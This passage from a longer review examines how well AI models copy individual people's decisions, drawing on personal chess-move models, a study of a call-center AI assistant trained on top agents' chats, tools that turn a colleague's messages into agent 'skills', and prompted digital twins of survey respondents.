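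The remaining option is to ask, and Tien and colleagues recommend asking for more comparisons as learning proceeds, so that the answers can separate real causes from things that merely accompany them. A comparison between a spoon at the mouth and one behind the head would have revealed the feeding robot's mistake. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) looks for similar evidence in clinicians' existing notes, which it uses to compare courses of treatment.

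*Learning from Disagreement* (2026) proposes that an AI system learn from the occasions when clinicians override its recommendations. Overrides should become rarer as the system learns the judgment behind them. The paper contrasts this approach with earlier work that treats a clinician's departure from a learned policy as a sign of error. That earlier approach would count the headache doctor's extra scans as errors, whatever his reasons.

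People's answers about their own reasons can also be unreliable. The shoppers who chose stockings by position gave other reasons, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's statements about their own values change with the order of the questions. An override at least records a real disagreement at the moment of decision, but a doctor who overrides a recommendation not to scan could still be acting from caution, fear or habit. The software could ask for a reason, but a doctor who fears lawsuits is unlikely to write that in a patient's file.

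## Four hundred chess players, each with a model of their own

There is much less doubt about a chess player's motives than about the headache doctor's, because someone who starts a rated game is presumably trying to win it. Chess decisions can also be tested in a way that decisions in most jobs can't. Chess programs called *engines* play far better than any person, so an engine such as Stockfish can score every move by how much it lowers the player's chance of winning. Keen online players also leave much longer records than an adjuster does. Some people on Lichess, a free chess website, have played more than 40,000 games, with dozens of decisions in each.

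In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022) used these records to build a separate model of each of 400 amateur players. Each player had played at least 20,000 games and had an average rating between 1000 and 2000. (Ratings measure strength from results, and someone rated 200 points above an opponent should win about 75% of the time.) The team left out anyone with an official title, such as grandmaster.

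### Predicting one person's next move

The team started from Maia, a set of nine neural networks, one for each rating level from 1100 to 1900, that predict the moves of average players rather than search for the best move as an engine does. For each player, the team continued training the 1900 network on that player's games. Starting from a network closer to the player's own rating made little difference.

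The researchers trained each personal model on 80% of the player's games and tested it on other games by the same player. The test skipped the first ten moves of each game (five by each side), because players repeat their openings so often that these moves are easy to predict. To see how much data a personal model needs, the researchers also built models of some people who had played fewer games. The general model in this table is the Maia network closest to the player's rating.

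| Games played, at least | Games in training set (median) | Moves predicted, general model | Moves predicted, personal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,176 | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| 5,000 | 2,432 | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| 10,000 | 5,081 | 52.8% | 55.6% |
| 20,000 | 7,587 | 52.4% | 56.4% |
| 30,000 | 10,292 | 52.0% | 56.7% |
| 40,000 | 13,116 | 52.8% | 58.0% |

Across the 400 players, the personal models gained an average of 4 to 5 percentage points over the general model. For the players with the fewest games, the personal models did worse than the general one, probably because they overfitted to those few games.

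A gain of 4 or 5 points is about as large as the gap between Maia and ordinary engines, which aren't designed to play like people. The personal models did worse than Maia on other people's games, so the gain was specific to each player and not a general improvement at predicting chess players.

Memorized openings don't explain the gain either. The personal models kept their lead throughout the game, even though by the thirtieth move almost none of the positions had occurred in training. The habits the models had learned to predict also seem to have lasted, since the models were slightly more accurate on games from December 2020, after all the training games, than on test games from the earlier period.

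Even the best group's models missed 42% of moves. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning to Imitate with Less* that the same player won't always make the same move in the same position, so some of those misses were unavoidable. As with the adjuster, the match rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the same person would repeat a choice.

### Identifying the player

The team then took 100 games by one of the 400 players, ran all 400 personal models on them and picked the model that predicted the most moves. That model belonged to the right player 98.3% of the time, compared with 0.25% for random guessing.

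Small advantages add up over many moves. Suppose the right model predicts 55% of a player's moves and each wrong model predicts 50%. If the player makes 35 moves a game, then over 100 games, or 3,500 moves, the right model correctly predicts 1,925 moves on average and each wrong model 1,750. If the models' correct predictions are independent, the standard deviation of this 175-move lead is about 42. A particular wrong model would score higher than the right one about once in 70,000 attempts, and at least one of the 399 wrong models would do so about 0.5% of the time.

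With only ten games, the lead falls to about 18 moves and the typical effect of luck to 13, so one of the wrong models would usually score highest. The real models did much better, identifying the player from ten games 86% of the time, or 47% without the first ten moves of each game. The models probably agree on many obvious moves, which leaves less room for luck than if each model matched moves independently.

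McIlroy-Young and colleagues also prove a more cautious result. If wrong models predict a share p of the moves (at least half), and the right one predicts p(1 + ε), the right model wins with probability at least 1 − δ among n players once the number of moves exceeds

(24/ε²) × [ln n + ln(1/δ)]

With p = 0.5, ε = 0.1, 400 players and a 90% chance of success, this comes to about 19,900 moves. Doubling the number of players adds only about 1,700 moves, but halving the right model's advantage quadruples the total. A firm could therefore use logs to tell the members of a large staff apart fairly easily, as long as each person's model has some consistent advantage in predicting that person's choices.

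Identifying someone takes much less accuracy than reproducing what they do. A model that mispredicts four moves in ten can still almost always identify the right player.

### Mistakes as a signature

The team repeated the test using only blunders, which they defined as moves that cut the player's chance of winning by more than 10%. Accuracy rose from 98.3% to 98.9%. If they tested each player once, that is a difference of only two or three players. But only about 35% of all moves counted as blunders, so the models did at least as well with roughly a third of the moves.

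The size of the mistakes was almost no help in identifying a player. A simple classifier that received only how much each move worsened the player's position, and not the move itself, was right at most 1.4% of the time. Players of similar strength make different mistakes, though the mistakes may be similar in size.

This is good evidence that the models captured systematic errors, since random slips wouldn't distinguish one person from another in this way. The personal models also gave higher probabilities than Maia did to the moves people actually played, both good and bad. If a player's own model assigns a high probability to a certain blunder and Maia doesn't, the blunder is probably a habit of that player, and a coach could use it to choose practice positions.

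However, much of what identifies a player is in the opening. *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style* (McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that identifies players without predicting their moves, and compares it with simply matching five of each player's opening moves. Given 100 games, the matching picked the right person out of 2,844 about 93% of the time. Without the moves before move 15, it was right only 24% of the time, while the full program was still right 86% of the time.

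An opening repertoire is a kind of shortcut, since the player studies the moves once and then repeats them without working them out again, but it can change quickly. The researchers split individual players' games as White by first move, a king's pawn or a queen's pawn. By the program's measure, the two sets differed on average as much as games by two different people.

### Copies from twenty games

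The 2022 method trained half of its players' models on fewer than 2,500 games each. Tang and colleagues say it needed 5,000, but that is how many games the players had played. They estimate that 5,000 games take about 1,000 hours to play, and fewer than 1% of Lichess players have played that many.

The Maia4All method needs only 20 games to copy a player. It first trains one network on *prototypes*, players at every level who have long records. For a newcomer, a second network finds the most similar prototypes, and the copy starts as a blend of them. Further training adjusts the blend to the newcomer's moves. The general model predicted 51.4% of moves, the blend alone 51.7%, and the adjusted copy 53.2%. With 500 games the copy reached only about 53.7%, so most of the gain came from the first 20 games.

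*Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale* (Omi, Caccia et al., 2025) shares even more between players, using one network for all 47,864 people in its data. The network contains small add-on modules, and each player has a list of 256 numbers that sets how much of each module to use. The general network predicted 54.4% of moves, and adding the personal lists raised this to 59.0%. Accuracy for individual players ranged from 45% to 69%, so some people are far easier to copy than others.

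To check that the lists described lasting habits, Omi and colleagues divided the games of each of 50 players into 50 parts and learned a separate list from each part. Lists from the same player resembled each other much more than lists from different players did. The method also identified a player from 100 games with 94.4% accuracy among all 47,864 people, and with 99.8% accuracy among the original 400.

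These results suggest a compromise between cloning a professional from her own short record and pooling everyone's. A firm could train a model on the whole staff's records to learn most of the job, then use hers to learn only where she differs. But this requires many colleagues who do the same job under the same rules, and a blend of similar people is a poor fit for an expert who is useful because she is unlike them.

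General models have improved too. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender et al., 2026) presents Maia-3, which predicts 57.1% of moves without any personal model. That is about as accurate as the 2022 personal models of people who had played 30,000 games, although the tests used different positions. A new personal model therefore has to predict a player's moves better than these improved general models do to show that it has captured anything individual.

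### Why grandmasters are harder

McIlroy-Young and colleagues tried to build personal models of grandmasters but did not get similar gains. They suggest that the strongest players mostly play moves close to the best available, which engines already predict well. If so, a personal model has fewer characteristic mistakes to learn.

Strong players are also harder to tell apart. The identification program, using only moves from the fifteenth onward, picked the right person out of 2,157 high-ranked players 30.8% of the time, compared with 86% for ordinary players. Part of the drop may be because the program had trained only on amateurs and the high-ranked players' games tended to be faster.

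More recent work has had modest success. Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, modeled 16 leading players of the twentieth century, including Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov. Personalization raised accuracy from 45.0% to 45.5% on average but lowered it slightly for three players. The team adjusted only a short list of numbers in the network for each player. The network's highest category grouped together everyone rated above 2000, so its starting point was well below these players' level.

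Sogliuzzo and colleagues argue that counting matched moves penalizes natural variation. They propose comparing the overall spread of a copy's moves with the player's, on a scale where 0 means identical. When they made the copies look several moves ahead, the average distance between copy and player fell from 0.141 to 0.101, compared with 0.046 between two sets of the player's own games. The researchers warn that looking ahead may merely have smoothed the spread. With looking ahead, the copies matched only 26.3% of the players' actual moves, so they had evidently lost a good deal of the players' judgment about particular positions.

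Hanna (2026), in *Amadeus*, used two methods to model eight current grandmasters, including Magnus Carlsen. With both, each grandmaster's own model fitted his unseen moves better than the other seven models did. But on average, the personal models gave the move he played only about 0.7% or 0.9% more probability than a general model did, depending on the method. These figures are relative, so a 50% probability would become about 50.4%.

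Hanna then had the models play each other and compared the results with 1,609 real games between the eight men that the models had not trained on. One method brought the mix of openings closer to the real one, reducing the distance from 0.555 to 0.437 on a scale where 1 means no overlap. Of the 40,320 ways to assign the eight models to the eight players, the correct one matched the real openings best. But the same method did not improve the match with real wins, draws and losses. The other method improved that match a little and the match with real openings hardly at all. A chess engine steered all the models away from weak moves, which may have hidden some differences between the players.

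Employers usually want to copy their best people, but the best chess players are the hardest to tell apart. This may not be true in other jobs, because most chess positions have an objectively best move and strong players converge on it. The insurance adjusters who paid such different amounts on identical claims had evidently not converged on a shared answer.

### What happens to rare mistakes

*Otter* (Kumar S, 2026) is a general model that predicts moves from the board, the last 20 moves and the time left on the clock. It predicted 55.2% of moves correctly, and the move played was among its top five 91% of the time. But Kumar S reports that it underpredicted blunders, tending to predict a sensible move when the player made a serious mistake. The paper does not measure how large this effect is.

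This can be reconciled with the finding that personal models predict their players' blunders. Suppose that in a certain kind of position a player makes a sound retreat 70% of the time and loses the queen in three different ways, 10% of the time each. A model with exactly the right probabilities will still rank the retreat as the most likely move. Like the adjuster's copy, it reproduces the blunders only if it picks moves at random according to those probabilities.

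A copy that always chooses the retreat matches the player 70% of the time, while one that chooses each move as often as the player does matches only 52% of the time (0.7² + 3 × 0.1²). An employer who selects a copy by its match rate will therefore tend to get one that leaves out occasional errors.

Kumar S also attributes the problem to training, in which rare events carry little weight. Rarity alone need not distort the odds, since behavioral cloning scores best when the model's odds for each move match how often the person plays it. McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that the probability their models gave the most likely move closely matched how often that move was correct. But a model may have too few examples to learn which positions lead to which rare mistakes.

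Information about the clock can make some mistakes easier to predict. Adding the time control and remaining time to Otter raised its accuracy by 2.4 points beyond what the previous moves had added, at every level of play. A mistake that looks random on the board may have happened because the player had, for example, only ten seconds left to think.

### Beating the players in the data

Choosing the most likely move can also make a copy stronger than the people it learned from, much as regression models beat the psychologists whose ratings they were fitted to. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three models on Lichess games, capping the players' ratings at 1000, 1300 and 1500. A setting called *temperature* controls how strongly a model favors the more likely moves. At 1, it picks each move with the probability it has assigned to that move. Lower settings exaggerate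 the differences, so at 0.5 a move three times as likely as another becomes nine times as likely. Near 0, the model almost always plays the most likely move.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models limited to 1000 and 1300 both played at roughly a 1500 level, but the third did not surpass the players it was trained on. For the first model, the low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, and by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they blunder at an important moment, which differs from player to player.

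A small example shows why the differences matter. Three players, Ana, Ben and Cleo, each usually get one kind of position wrong. The table lists how often each player finds the sound move.

| Position | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Pooled model's odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| 2 | 80% | 20% | 80% | 60% |
| 3 | 80% | 80% | 20% | 60% |

Each player finds the sound move 60% of the time overall, and a model trained on all their games does the same at a temperature of 1. At a temperature near 0, the model plays the sound move every time, because that move is the most likely one in all three positions. The effect is like having the players vote on each move, so that the majority overrules individual mistakes.

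If Ben and Cleo had the same weakness as Ana, the pooled odds would be 20%, 80% and 80%. At a low temperature, the model would always choose wrongly in position 1 and correctly in the other two, for a score of 67%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a lack of variety limited their third model. In positions common enough to compare, the choices of players rated up to 1500 varied less than those of the groups with lower rating limits.

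A copy of Ana alone has the same odds as a model of three players who share her weakness. It also scores 67%, compared with her 60%, because the clean-up effect removes her slips in positions 2 and 3. Zhang and colleagues prove a version of this for a single expert who plays perfectly except for moves chosen completely at random. Ana, by contrast, usually errs in position 1, where she finds the sound move one time in five and her copy never does. If she had a second weak position, she would score 40% and her copy only 33%.

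Whether a low temperature helps a copy of one person therefore depends on how much of her trouble comes from slips rather than habits. McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested how well their personal models predicted moves, not how well the models played, so their results don't show which of the 400 players would lose to their own copy. Adding Ben's and Cleo's games would correct Ana's mistake in position 1 but would also remove a habit a program could use to recognize her.

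## Call-center agents: advice learned from the best performers

Pooling chess players' games corrects a mistake only where most of the players find the right move. An employer who knows which staff get the best results can also give their examples more weight. The maker of an AI assistant for customer support did this. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied what happened when a large company gave the assistant to its agents.

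The company sells business software to small American firms. Its support agents, most of them in the Philippines, answer questions about payroll, taxes and account access by text chat. A chat averages about 40 minutes, and the agent spends most of that time working out what is wrong. The study covers 5,172 agents and 3 million chats, and 1,636 of the agents used the assistant.

### Training on the chats that went well

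The assistant's maker built it by further training GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, on past chats labeled with outcomes such as whether the agent solved the problem and how long it took. This training gave more weight to chats by top performers. Additional training favored replies that expressed empathy and pointed to the right technical documents.

Giving a chat extra weight in the cloning formula has the same effect as entering it in the log several times. Suppose 100 customers can't log in. In 80 of the chats, the agent resets the password immediately, which solves 48 of the problems. In the other 20, all handled by top performers, the agent first asks what is on the customer's screen, which solves 18. A clone trained on all 100 chats equally would ask the question 20% of the time. If the company discards the unsolved chats, the share rises only to 27% (18 of 66), because most of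 the solved chats still begin with a reset. If it also counts each top performer's chat three times, the question becomes the most likely reply, at 53% (54 of 102).

Outcome labels can mislead too. The assistant learned to associate phrases like "Happy to help you get this fixed asap" with good results. Such phrases may reassure customers, or they may correlate with good results only because good agents tend to write them.

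During a chat, the assistant showed the agent, but not the customer, suggested replies and links to the company's internal technical documents. The agent could send a suggestion, edit it or ignore it. The assistant offered nothing on topics where it had too little training data.

### Who gained

After a pilot in August 2020, the company introduced the assistant mainly over the following fall and winter. Two trainers ran all the introductory sessions and the budget limited the number of users, so agents on the same team started at different times. This let Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare how each agent's work changed once the agent had access with how other agents' work changed over the same months, adjusting for experience.

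The average agent solved 0.30 more problems per hour, a gain of 15%. The gain depended heavily on the agent's skill and experience:

| Skill before access | Extra problems solved per hour | Time in the job at access | Extra problems solved per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 0.53 | Under 1 month | 0.71 |
| Second fifth | 0.32 | 1–2 months | 0.39 |
| Middle fifth | 0.30 | 3–6 months | 0.36 |
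| Fourth fifth | 0.26 | 7–12 months | 0.34 |
| Highest fifth | 0.02 | Over 12 months | 0.03 |

The least skilled fifth improved by 36%. The changes for the most skilled and the most experienced agents were too small to distinguish from zero. After two months, new agents who had the assistant from the start were solving 2.5 problems an hour. Agents without it took eight to ten months to reach that rate.

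On average, neither the share of problems solved (82% beforehand) nor customer satisfaction changed detectably. Both improved among less skilled agents and fell slightly among the most skilled.

Managers chose who got the assistant first, and the agents they chose were already more productive. The comparison adjusts for lasting differences between agents, and other methods estimate the average gain at between 0.22 and 0.58 problems solved per hour. In the pilot, the company picked 22 users at random, and they gained 0.20 problems per hour. The researchers had no record of who was in the control group, so they compared these agents with everyone who lacked access.

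### Did tacit practice pass from one agent to another?

Top agents ask more questions before offering a solution, and they know when a customer needs calming down. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that the assistant passed on practices like these, including some that top agents use but can't explain.

Part of their evidence is the similarity of agents' messages, which they scored on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. Compared with each other, messages from the most and least skilled agents scored 0.55 without the assistant and 0.61 with it. This is a sizable change, given that a skilled agent's own messages from before and after getting the assistant scored only 0.67. The least skilled agents also changed their wording more than the most skilled did. But two agents who paste in the same suggestions will sound alike even if neither has learned anything. The researchers call this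 analysis "only suggestive," since the topics of the chats may also have changed.

Agents followed 38% of the suggestions on average. The 20% of agents who followed the fewest in their first month improved by 0.21 problems solved per hour, and the 20% who followed the most improved by 0.43. Following the advice may have caused the larger improvement, or the agents who stood to gain most may have been more willing to follow it.

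Software outages provide a better test, because the suggestions disappeared for minutes or hours at a time. Agents who had been using the assistant still finished chats roughly 15% to 25% faster than before they had it, though they should have slowed to their old pace if they had only been pasting in text. The improvement was clearer after several months of use than soon after adoption. It appeared among agents who had followed the advice closely from the start, but not among those who had mostly ignored it.

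However, outages were rare and the estimates are noisy. In the later months they range from about 2 to 9 minutes saved per chat, and some can't be distinguished from zero. The paper's appendix also shows that the chats of agents who followed the advice closely had been getting shorter by about three minutes before they got the assistant, so some of the later improvement might have happened without the assistant. For individual chats, the researchers knew only the length, not whether the agent solved the problem, so the agents may have learned to be quicker without becoming better at diagnosis.

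Faster lookup is another possible explanation. A link to the right document gives the agent written knowledge, not tacit knowledge. The assistant shortened chats by 11% on the two most common topics, 14% on moderately rare ones and 12% on the rarest. It also helped more with topics that the agent had seldom handled. Agents could have been finding documents faster or borrowing a skilled colleague's approach, and either would fit this pattern. Even the outage results could come from agents remembering what they had read. Because agents got suggested replies and links together, the study can't separate the effects of the two.

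Fluency is less convincing as the main explanation. Agents' scores on a five-point scale of how native their English seemed rose by 0.25 in the Philippines and 0.16 in the United States, from an average of about 4.6. Ready-made sentences save typing, but they should do so for top agents too, and top agents' chats got no shorter. Customers were also no more satisfied on average.

The tutoring experiment by Cho and colleagues included a comparison that the call-center study lacked. Some novices received guidance that the language model had written without seeing any expert's replies, so the researchers could check whether the records of expert behavior added anything. They found that guidance drawn from those records did help novices. This supports the idea that a model can pass expert practice on to beginners, but it doesn't show how much of the call-center gain came from this.

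### What separates this from copying one person

A clone of the company's best agent would keep any of that agent's habits that leave problems unsolved or make chats drag on. Training on outcomes discourages those habits, but it can't remove mistakes that the outcome measure misses. The company used the text of the chat and the customer's later contacts to judge whether an agent had solved a problem, so bad tax advice that nobody noticed would count as a success.

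Pooling many agents' chats also dilutes what is distinctive about each agent, good or bad. Ekelhart and colleagues describe this as turning skilled workers' know-how into a resource that belongs to the organization, and point out that nobody can separate individual workers' contributions once a model has been trained on them. The study therefore provides little evidence about what a copy of any single agent would contain.

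A bad suggestion did harm only if the human agent sent it, and the agent could steer the conversation back afterward. The assistant's errors therefore had less chance to build up than a cloned driver's. The 15% gain came from agents and assistant working together, and it doesn't show how well the assistant would handle a customer alone, since agents rejected most of its suggestions.

### The agents who supplied the examples

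Top performers provided many of the examples, but their own productivity barely rose. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the advice may have distracted these agents or tempted them to accept an adequate reply when they could have written a better one. Yet top performers followed suggestions more often over time, and the increase was as fast as among other agents.

If top agents increasingly send the assistant's suggestions, their chats will contain fewer new solutions for it to learn from, which could weaken later versions. The researchers saw no decline during the study. Agents who started with later versions gained about as much in their first month as those who started with earlier ones.

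The assistant could also reduce top agents' pay. Managers estimated that bonuses made up 20% to 40% of a typical agent's take-home pay, and said that companies commonly raise targets when too many agents meet them. A top agent could then face a higher target because her colleagues had started using her methods. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that firms may need to reward people for the training examples they produce. Without such a reward, staff may hold back what they know. Ekelhart and colleagues cite evidence that workers do this when they expect their knowledge to be used against them, though with an assistant it might mean giving up a tool they need for the job.

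### Results from other workplaces

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger randomized experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. For four weeks in early 2024, 2,895 of 5,940 fairly new support agents had an AI assistant that suggested a diagnosis and a solution. These agents identified the customer's problem 7.9% faster, and their ratings rose by 0.04 on a five-point scale. Customers came back with the same problem as often as before. Company rules fixed which solutions agents could offer, so better advice could do little to change the outcome.

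Ratings rose by an estimated 0.81 points among the lowest-rated fifth of agents and fell by 0.28 among the highest-rated fifth. Customers of the highest-rated agents also returned slightly more often. Ni and colleagues found that these agents spent more time in other open chats and replied more slowly. They doubt that overreliance on the assistant was the cause, because the top agents used it least.

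Some of the apparent narrowing of the ratings gap between weak and strong agents may be due to chance. Agents were grouped by their ratings from the previous four weeks, and those who had merely been unlucky would tend to recover anyway. Among the lowest-rated agents who got the assistant, average ratings rose from 2.18 to 2.98. The estimated effect is about as large as that rise, which leaves almost no room for such a recovery. Weighted equally, the effects across the five groups also average about 0.16, four times the effect for all agents.

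A smaller randomized experiment by Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas also found larger gains for newcomers. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, it followed 138 agents through more than 250,000 conversations. Suggested replies made agents 22% faster on average and would make a brand-new agent about 70% faster, an effect comparable to nearly five months of experience. But the suggestions barely improved the mood of customers with repeat complaints, whose problems lay in the company's operations.

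AI can also help skilled agents more than less skilled ones. The review *AI and jobs* (2025) describes a telemarketing experiment in which a chatbot handled the start of each sale and passed the remaining customers to 40 human agents. Skilled agents benefited more because the chatbot had filtered out uninterested customers and left the harder conversations. Unlike the support assistants, which advised agents who still did the whole job, this chatbot took over part of it.

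Whether novices keep what they gain is less certain. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) compares the outage results with a field experiment on nearly 1,000 high-school students. Unrestricted access to an AI tutor raised their practice grades by 48%, but after losing it they scored 17% lower on an exam than students who had never had it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) likewise found that people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse once it was gone, while those who did more of the reasoning themselves improved more. Experienced workers can lose skill too. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) cites a study in which doctors became worse at spotting precancerous growths without AI after using it routinely during colonoscopies.

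In the call center, by contrast, the agents who relied on the advice most did better than the others when they had to work without it. This may be because an agent can remember a good diagnostic question and reuse it with the next customer, whereas copying the answer to one problem doesn't teach a student to solve the next.

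## Language models given a file about one person

The maker of the call-center assistant changed a language model by training it on past chats. Most digital twins imitate someone more cheaply, by leaving the model as it is and putting a description of that person before every question.

A language model assigns odds to the next piece of text, given all the text that comes before it. Training sets the model's *weights*, the adjustable numbers that the cloning formula calls θ. The text before the answer is the *prompt*. The two kinds of copy differ in what they change:

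trained clone: π_θ(action | situation), with θ fitted to her record

prompted twin: π_θ(action | situation, file about her), with θ fixed

The insurance adjuster's file might include some of her old letters and a statement that she distrusts claims on new policies. For each claim, software sends the model the file, then the claim, then a request to predict her decision. This doesn't change the model's weights, so the software has to send the file again with the next claim.

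Behavioral cloning adjusts a model's weights to fit a professional's recorded decisions. Prompting a language model with a file about her leaves the weights unchanged, so if the model gives her actual decision on a burst pipe a probability of only 0.1, nothing in the procedure corrects it. But prompting doesn't require thousands of recorded decisions, anyone can read and edit the file, and the model can answer questions that never came up in her work.

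When the file has nothing relevant, the model relies on what it learned from other people's writing. A clone trained on the adjuster's payments would repeat her mistake about wet timber floors. A model given a file that doesn't mention floors would probably pay those claims properly, and so imitate her less accurately, because its training text contains plenty about warped timber.

### From a review comment to a rule

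*COLLEAGUE.SKILL* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source program from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory that automatically writes files about individual people. Its main purpose is to keep some of a teammate's know-how after they leave. A *skill* here is a folder of instructions that an AI agent loads when a task needs it. The same folder works in several agents, including Claude Code and Codex.

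The user supplies an alias, a few optional facts about the person, and source material such as chats, emails, review comments, design documents and screenshots. The program extracts the person's procedures, standards and rules of thumb into a file called work.md, and their way of communicating into persona.md. It then makes one skill from both files and a separate skill from each, so a team can use the work rules without imitating the person's manner.

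Zhou and colleagues give the example of a code reviewer who checks for security problems, including exposure of sensitive data, before raising less important matters. They don't show the messages behind these criteria, so the details below are invented to illustrate how messages could lead to one such rule.

1. An engineer comments on a colleague's code. The page sends a customer's whole record, including the phone number, when the app displays only the name. She wants this fixed before anyone discusses variable names.
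2. The program finds several comments like this one and adds a rule to work.md: "Check what data the response exposes before commenting on style."
3. The program copies the rule into the combined skill, and a teammate installs the skill in a coding agent.
4. After the engineer has left, someone writes code that sends out customers' home addresses. The agent loads the skill, so her rule now precedes the new code in the prompt, and the agent's review begins with the addresses.
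5. A former teammate objects that she never asked for this on internal pages that only staff could open. The program saves the old version, rewrites that section of work.md and rebuilds the skill.

Corrections to someone's manner use a different format, with three fields called *scene*, *wrong* and *correct*. For the engineer, the scene might be pointing out a data leak to a new employee. The wrong entry might be a flat order to fix it, and the correct entry a question about whether the app needs the phone number.

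The program missed the exception for internal pages because her comments record only her objections. When she let a full record pass, she probably wrote nothing, just as a surgeon's video shows nothing when the surgeon decides against a drug. A clone trained on every code change she reviewed, including the ones she approved without comment, could learn the exception without anyone stating it. The correction also came from a teammate's memory of her, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that corrections can build the editor's bias into the skill.

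A work file is therefore more like the 151 rules from Campbell Soup's cooker expert than like a clone. The main differences are that software writes the rules and a language model applies them, using its general knowledge for cases they don't cover.

Zhou and colleagues describe their own claim as "a narrower claim than behavioral cloning." They don't claim that a skill reproduces the person or improves anyone's work, and they report no test of either. Their suggested tests include checking whether a skill catches the same problems in code as the expert it came from, and whether correcting one thing breaks another. They also propose comparing the full skill with work-only and persona-only versions made from the same material.

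### Distilling and anti-distilling

By late May 2026, about 18,500 users of the code-sharing site GitHub had starred the project, and its public gallery listed 215 skills from 165 contributors. Zhou and colleagues treat these figures as evidence of the skills' spread, not their quality. The program can import messages from Feishu, DingTalk and WeChat, which many Chinese offices use. It also has settings for imitating public figures and people in the user's private life.

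Many workers in China saw the project as a threat, because a company that has "distilled" an employee into a file may think it no longer needs them. One response was anti-distill, a tool for people whose employers tell them to write a skill about their own work. It rewrites the skill to look complete but leave out the knowledge that makes the person hard to replace.

For example, the engineer's rule about exposed data could become "Follow good security practice in every review." Nobody could call this wrong, but it adds nothing, because a language model can already give that advice. A manager reading the file might not notice the problem. Running the agent on old code changes with and without the file would reveal it, because the agent's comments would be no closer to the engineer's with the file than without it. The same comparison would expose a file written in good faith that contains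 nothing specific to the person it describes.

An employee can make a written description less informative in minutes, but doing the same to a log of what she approved and rejected is much harder, because she would have to do her job differently while the software was recording.

### Employee twins as products

Some companies sell twins of employees or make them for their own staff. Viven, a start-up, builds them from employees' emails, messages and documents, so colleagues can ask the twin questions when the person is unavailable. Sensay offers replicas intended to preserve what departing employees know. Bloor Research, a technology analyst firm, has twins of its own staff under the name Digital Me.

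The companies' accounts describe what the twins are for but don't measure how often a twin gives the answer its employee would have given. Satisfied users are also weak evidence of that, because a twin could be very useful for looking up facts and no better than a generic model at predicting the employee's judgment. If a colleague asks which supplier the employee chose in March, the twin can find the answer in an email, as an ordinary search could, but it has to predict whether the employee would approve a new supplier.

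Most of the measured results concern digital twins of survey respondents and consumers, and companies also sell such twins. According to Peng and colleagues, the start-up Simile, whose product is based on one of the studies described below, raised $100 million.

### Close answers and correct rankings

In the 19 studies by Peng and colleagues, twins given a full personal record were barely more accurate than twins given only demographic facts, though their answers correlated more strongly with the people's. The accuracy score makes weak predictions look good. If people's answers were spread evenly along a scale, a twin that always chose the midpoint would miss by a quarter of the scale on average and score 0.75, about the same as the twins with a full record.

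Peng and colleagues use an example to explain how correlation can improve while accuracy hardly changes. In it, two people with similar demographics rate how strongly they feel they lack control on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | First person | Second person | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own answers | 2 | 4 | |
| Twins with demographics only | 3 | 3 | 0.833 |
| Twins with the full record | 3 | 5 | 0.833 |

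Every twin's answer is off by one point, a sixth of the scale, so the twins with the full record are no more accurate than the others. But only the twins with the full record show that the second person feels less in control than the first. On the actual survey question, the full record raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

An insurer needs accuracy if it wants to know how much the adjuster would pay on a claim, but correlation matters more if it only wants to know whether she would be stricter than a colleague. A twin whose estimates were always $500 too high would get every payment wrong, but the insurer could still use it to rank her against her colleagues if their twins' estimates were too high by the same amount.

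Researchers can also calculate the correlation across questions for one person, which is usually higher. Nearly everyone rates honesty above theft, so a twin can reproduce much of the pattern in a person's answers without knowing anything about that person. Only a correlation across people on the same question tests whether the twins distinguish one person from another.

By that standard, the twins in the 19 studies remained too close to the unmodified model. On average, their answers were 0.175 of the scale away from those of a model with no personal information and 0.252 away from the real people's answers. On 154 of 164 questions, the twins' answers also varied less than the people's.

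Part of the trouble was that the 500 questions in the record evidently didn't cover much of what would have predicted the new answers, so a better language model could have improved the results only to a limited extent. Peng and colleagues gave a conventional statistical program the same personal records, plus up to 650 other participants' answers to the question it had to predict, and its correlation still stayed below 0.29. The twins, which had seen nobody's answers to the new questions, did as well on correlation as this program did with about 180 people's answers.

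### Two-hour interviews

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built twins of 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewed each person for about two hours, starting with their life story. In the study's latest version, the language model Claude Opus 5.5 used the transcript to predict the person's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire on subjects such as politics, religion and family. The participants answered the same questions again two weeks later, which measured how consistent their own answers were.

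| Basis of the prediction | Answers matched | As a share of people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

The last column divides each result by 79.5%. An earlier version of the study reported adjusted scores of 0.74 for demographics, 0.83 for interviews and 0.86 for interviews plus surveys, according to *Synthetic Personalities*.

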